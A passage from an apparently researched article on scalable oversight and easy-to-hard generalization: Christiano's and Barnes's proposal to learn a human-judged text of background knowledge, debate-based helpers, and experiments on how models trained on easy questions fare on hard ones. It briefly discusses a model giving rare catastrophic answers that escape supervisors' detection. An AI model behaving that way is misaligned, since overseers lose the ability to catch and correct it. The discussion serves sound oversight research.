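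Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. In $D$ all the huskies stand on snow, while in $D^*$ some stand on grass. One candidate text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf. Another defines it as a dog in a picture whose bottom half has many white pixels. Both fit $D$ equally well, so a network trained directly on $D$ could learn either. People find the first far more plausible and can use it to recognise a husky on grass.

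The same could happen with addition. A text describing rule B fits every carry-free sum and is shorter than one that explains carrying. But it implies that seven apples and six apples make three apples, which anyone who can count would find absurd. The scheme would select rule A if the people judging the texts saw that consequence, but rule B if they judged only by how simple the instructions looked.

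### Objections to the scheme and Christiano's replies

Searching for $Z$ may be much harder than ordinary network training, since one can't improve a long text through small numerical adjustments. Christiano called this an interesting research problem and was fairly optimistic about it. He suggested that people propose texts and changes to them, and that a model learn to imitate these proposals to guide the search. The more recent *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* searches over plain-language instructions, but scores them by a reward rather than by how plausible people find them.

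Text may also be a poor way to record what a network knows. Barnes notes that conveying everything a vision model has learned about images would take an enormous amount of text. She considers making $Z$ a neural network with notes on what each part does, so that people could rely on a part that detects fluffy coats without following its calculations. But the notes might be false. Calling a snow detector a "husky detector" fits the training photographs just as well, so people would have to notice from the network's structure that it ignores ears and tails. Christiano later came to think that $Z$ would have to resemble the network's own structure and be about as large as its weights. He said this seemed really hard and was perhaps only a restatement of the original problem.

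Human judgement sets another limit. Christiano wrote that even if the search succeeds, the forecasts would be only as good as those of a person who had read some notes, and worse than those of someone who had spent years studying $D$. He proposed letting AI systems help with the judging. $Z$ could then be a whole library, and two models could debate what it implies about a question, each quoting short passages for a person to weigh. One reader objected that the helpers would themselves be networks trained on $D$ and then used on $D^*$, which is the extrapolation the scheme was meant to avoid. Christiano replied that one should train the helpers on both sets, or train separate helpers for each, and never train them on $D$ alone and then use them on $D^*$. The scheme therefore depends on debate or a similar method working at least as well here as it would need to in other applications, which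 he regarded as unproven.

Even if people gave perfect answers, the bound on the final network would limit only its average error. Suppose people label $N$ questions and the network then answers $10N$ more. A reader pointed out that a network could give a catastrophic answer with probability $1/(10N)$ each time, and so have about a 90% chance of giving none in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed and said that failures too rare to appear in a sample would need another remedy, such as *adversarial training*, which searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains on them. Such methods can work only if someone can recognise the bad answers the search finds. Without $Z$, he argued, people facing the hard questions couldn't do that, and the network might not be right even on average.

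## How trained models fare from easy to hard cases

In experiments, models trained on easy cases have varied in how well they do on hard ones, depending largely on what they had learned before that training and on how the experimenters defined "hard."

### Optimistic results from 2024

Hase and colleagues tested language models on hard questions under three conditions: with correct answers to some easy questions as examples, with correct answers to other hard questions, and with no examples. Their main measure, the *supervision gap recovered*, is the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy examples also provide:

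$$\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}.$$

Each term is an accuracy on hard test questions. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples give 80% of the gain that the hard ones do.

The questions covered school science, college-level science and mathematics, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. Hase and colleagues divided them into easy and hard in seven ways, including by school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. For example, an easy word problem took two or three steps and a hard one at least six. They gave their main model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, at most ten solved examples in its prompt. Easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, but the share fell when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, eighth-grade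 examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

Easy examples can be the better choice for training when hard ones are expensive or unreliable. In one test, training on easy examples gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows that a large recovered share doesn't imply a low error rate. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the three lower grades of competition problems, and it solved 14.9% of the problems in the two upper grades. A similar model trained on all five grades solved 13.7%. Training without the hard problems therefore didn't reduce accuracy on them, but the model still got about 85% of them wrong.

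Sun and colleagues had more success with a second model, an *evaluator*, which judges solutions instead of writing them. They trained it on easy problems and used it to score many attempts at each problem. A vote weighted by these scores beat a simple majority vote, with the largest advantage on harder problems. Sun and colleagues attribute this to judging a solution often being easier than finding one. In programming, using an evaluator trained only on introductory problems to choose the best of 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%.

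They also used the evaluator to provide rewards for *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on its own attempts and makes the well-scored ones more likely. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.8% to 34.0% across all five grades. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%.

### Ten levels of difficulty

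Kordi and colleagues found much weaker transfer when they used finer divisions and defined difficulty by what models get wrong. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest form, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

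$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 12% chance when its ability is two units lower. Kordi and colleagues chose the ability and difficulty values that best fit the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. The resulting order of difficulty barely changed when they used only a quarter of the models.

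The benchmarks ranged in size from 756 questions about long stories to 12,032 questions on expert knowledge. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. They then compared the results with each model's accuracy before training.

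Transfer was strongest between neighbouring bins and weakened with distance. At large distances, training sometimes left a model less accurate than before. On the expert-knowledge benchmark, models trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins but dropped off quickly and did poorly from the sixth bin onward. Transfer from hard to easy was no more reliable. On a benchmark of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions reduced accuracy on the easy ones. On arithmetic word problems, the four Qwen models showed moderate transfer, while the three Llama models showed none for most bins. Larger models were more accurate overall but followed the same pattern.

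These results conflict less with those of Hase and colleagues than they seem to. Hase and colleagues ask whether easy examples help as much as hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues ask whether training on one bin helps on another at all. On the school science benchmark, training on any bin made almost no difference to performance on the others, so the models may have had little to gain from it. The methods also differ. Putting a few examples in a prompt leaves a model's parameters unchanged, whereas Kordi and colleagues changed all of them, which can damage existing abilities. Some bins were also small, with about 76 questions each in the smallest benchmark.

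The mathematics benchmark shows how much the definition of difficulty matters. Kordi and colleagues used only problems from the highest of its five grades, so even their easiest bin contained only problems that Sun and colleagues would have called hard.

### Training on the hardest examples

In 2025 Benjamin Pikus, Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari and Burton Ye reported that when people can label only a limited number of examples, training on the ones the model finds hardest works best. Kordi and colleagues write that the same study found only minimal gains from easy examples. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) cites this result as a reason for training on the 5,399 hardest problems in a large mathematics collection.

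Pikus and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries each question several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above that question's average. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, none is above average and the question contributes nothing to training. The method therefore favours questions that the model gets right occasionally.

Experiments have found advantages for both easy and hard training data. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), a translation system required to use specified technical terms used them correctly 78.7% of the time after training only on easy examples and 89.9% after training on the same number of hard ones. A mixture with one hard example in four achieved 71% of this improvement. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), which trained models to imitate a stronger one, found that a broad mixture of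 difficulty levels generally beat either extreme.

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found the opposite for a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning on competition problems from the three lowest of five difficulty grades, the model solved 29.0% of grade-four problems, compared with 12.5% after training on all five grades. Training on the easy problems also worked better than training on an equally large random sample from all the grades, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. In *Chart-RL* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about charts, training on hard tasks raised scores on two benchmarks by 16.8% and 11.5%, while training on easy tasks lowered both by about 1%.

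A model's starting ability may explain much of this disagreement. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task where a model starts at some point on a chain, must find the end, and is rewarded only for a correct final answer. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain link by link if enough of its training examples start near the end. It then succeeds from starting points further back than any it has seen. If too few examples start near the end, training makes essentially no progress on long chains, even after an exponentially long time.

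The theorem does give a guarantee for hard cases, but that guarantee depends on how a particular model learns a particular task, not on a generalization bound. In this task, a long chain only repeats a step that the model already learns from short chains, so the theorem doesn't extend to tasks like carrying.

The experiments that favour hard data show how much worse a model might perform when its supervisor has no labels for hard cases. In the translation experiment, the difference was 11.2 percentage points.

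### Adding longer numbers

Addition is a cleaner test because a program can generate problems of any length and check every answer. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained T5 language models, already pretrained on a large collection of text, to add numbers of up to 15 digits. The models had 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and all of them scored zero on 20-digit numbers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite this result as covering models from 50 million to 3 billion parameters.

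Training on longer numbers helped. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the largest model got 98.8% of 60-digit sums right, although the 770-million-parameter model got only 44.2% and the 220-million-parameter model 86.2%. Adding more examples of the same lengths did not help beyond a certain point. A model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits got between 20% and 50% of 60-digit sums right, whether the training set had 100,000 examples or 10 million.

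During training, accuracy always reached 100% on familiar lengths, but on longer numbers it eventually started to fall. Tests on familiar lengths therefore couldn't show when to stop training. The models wrote each digit with a marker for its place value, and on long sums they would skip about ten places in the middle of the answer and then continue as normal. The mistakes had little to do with carrying.

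Later work improved the results by changing how models keep track of position. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) extended addition from 10 digits to 12, where the usual training gave no extrapolation. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) added information to each digit about its place in the number. Models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits then got up to 99% of 100-digit sums right. The designers knew that addition matches digits by place value, and they made that match easier to learn. Lee and colleagues also reached 100 digits by training a model on its own answers to gradually longer sums.

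*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* reports that a model trained on five-digit by three-digit products learned to multiply 35-digit numbers by three-digit ones when 50 of its 5,000 training examples were long. With so few long examples, the Occam bound on the error rate for long problems would be 231% even for a rule of only 160 bits, so the bound could not have guaranteed this success.

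*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports a much larger jump in models with a built-in structure suited to step-by-step procedures. After training on numbers of at most three digits, several could add 5,000-digit numbers. Others went from five-digit to 1,000-digit multiplication. The binary versions learned addition from only 25 to 75 training traces. The researchers also constructed false rules that reproduce every trace, so the data alone did not single out the correct rule. The models' structure and training procedure must have favoured it. Success still varied with the training schedule, and more training did not always help.

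Ordinary transformers are less dependable. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes large increases in length as hard to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), language models got worse at handling texts longer than their training texts if training went on too long. The decline came earliest with *weight decay*, a standard technique that keeps parameters small. Ge and colleagues treat small parameters as a sign of simplicity, but here weight decay made extrapolation worse. *Dropout*, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, substantially reduced the problem.

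### What a model learned before the experiment

When a language model does well on hard questions after being given only easy examples, it may have inferred the right rule from those examples. It may also have been trained on similar hard questions during *pretraining*, the initial training on a large collection of text. The easy examples would then only show the model which of its existing abilities to use. In that case, the model's training data overlaps with the hard distribution, because the pretraining data includes hard problems, though nobody knows how many.

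Hase and colleagues favour the second explanation. They think easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and do not conclude that the examples teach entirely new skills. They also could not rule out that the test questions were in the pretraining data. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge the same problem.

The arithmetic results fit this explanation. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* notes that whole numbers with 15 or more digits almost never appear in print, so T5's pretraining would have given it little practice with 20-digit sums. Small models trained from scratch have no such practice. Chen and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments with such models and concluded that transformers seem unable to extend most tasks to longer inputs, though changing the format or the position information helps in some cases.

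Pretraining can also help with problems that a model is unlikely to have seen. Nogueira and colleagues gave T5 1,000 examples of addition in base 19, which must be very rare in ordinary text. It reached 97.6% accuracy on numbers equivalent to 15 decimal digits, while a model without pretraining scored zero. Memorised answers can't explain this difference. But the training and test numbers had the same range of lengths, so the experiment shows that pretraining makes addition easier to learn but doesn't test whether it helps a model extend addition to longer numbers.

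Testing a model on newly written questions would rule out memorised answers, but if the model was pretrained on thousands of university textbooks, its training data will still have included many similar hard questions. To tell whether it extrapolates from easy questions or relies on that earlier training, researchers have to control the pretraining data.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models of 100 million parameters entirely on word problems they had generated themselves, each with a known number of arithmetic operations. In one experiment, pretraining covered only problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the model could still solve some with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20, so it extrapolated only a short way beyond its training range.

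Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations then improved results on problems with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues found that such gains disappeared when the reinforcement learning used problems that pretraining already covered or problems far beyond the model's reach. This supports the idea that models can progress from easy to hard in small steps, but someone has to provide correct answers to problems just beyond those the model has mastered.

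A second experiment varied the share of pretraining problems that used a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that share was zero or 0.1%, later reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. At 1%, the skills carried over even to problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. People would probably not notice so little overlap in the data of a model pretrained on web text.

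The same approach would work for carry-free addition. Researchers could train a model from scratch on sums without carries, then test it on 357 + 416, which requires a carry. A pretrained model would be no use for this test, because its training data almost certainly included text about carrying.

Even if a model has the right ability, easy examples may draw out a different one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting a language model to judge whether a statement is true. One method trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using labelled comparisons of numbers, and then applied it to solutions of word problems. When the researchers changed some prompts so that a character agreed with one of two solutions at random, all the methods became less accurate, most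 by more than ten percentage points. Changes to verb tense, which are probably less salient to the model, usually lowered accuracy by less than two points.

The number comparisons contained no such character, so the classifier could not learn from them to ignore one. It resembles the rule that distinguishes cats from dogs correctly until a pixel turns yellow. Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier tests may have produced overly optimistic results because their datasets often lacked features more salient to the model than truth.

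### Hard for people and new to the model

A problem can be hard for people without being outside a model's training distribution. Kordi and colleagues found that a postgraduate question about depositing thin films was among the easiest for language models. A third-grade question about the effect of pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving was among the hardest. Long addition is also easy for people, but T5's training data did not include 20-digit sums.

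Neither kind of difficulty has a single reliable measure. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on school word problems, but −0.08 on competition mathematics. Estimates based on a model's own answers can also be unstable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) points out that a question can change difficulty category when researchers sample new answers from an unchanged model.

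Some experiments vary either the difficulty or the form of a problem while keeping the other roughly fixed. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), a change of form was a bigger obstacle for the models than an increase in difficulty. Training on simple planning problems helped with more complex ones under every method except plain fine-tuning. When the same kind of procedure was presented in a different form, the gain was close to zero or negative, although a two-stage training method did better.

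Training on hard data doesn't necessarily prepare a model for unfamiliar inputs either. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), training on difficult photographs raised a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.08% but lowered it by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in drawings, sculptures and other artworks.

The cases that matter most to a supervisor may be hard for people and new to the model, since few people will have written down correct answers. Benchmarks can't easily include these cases, because scoring a test requires correct answers. Hase and colleagues note that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, for which almost no amount of human effort would produce reliable labels.
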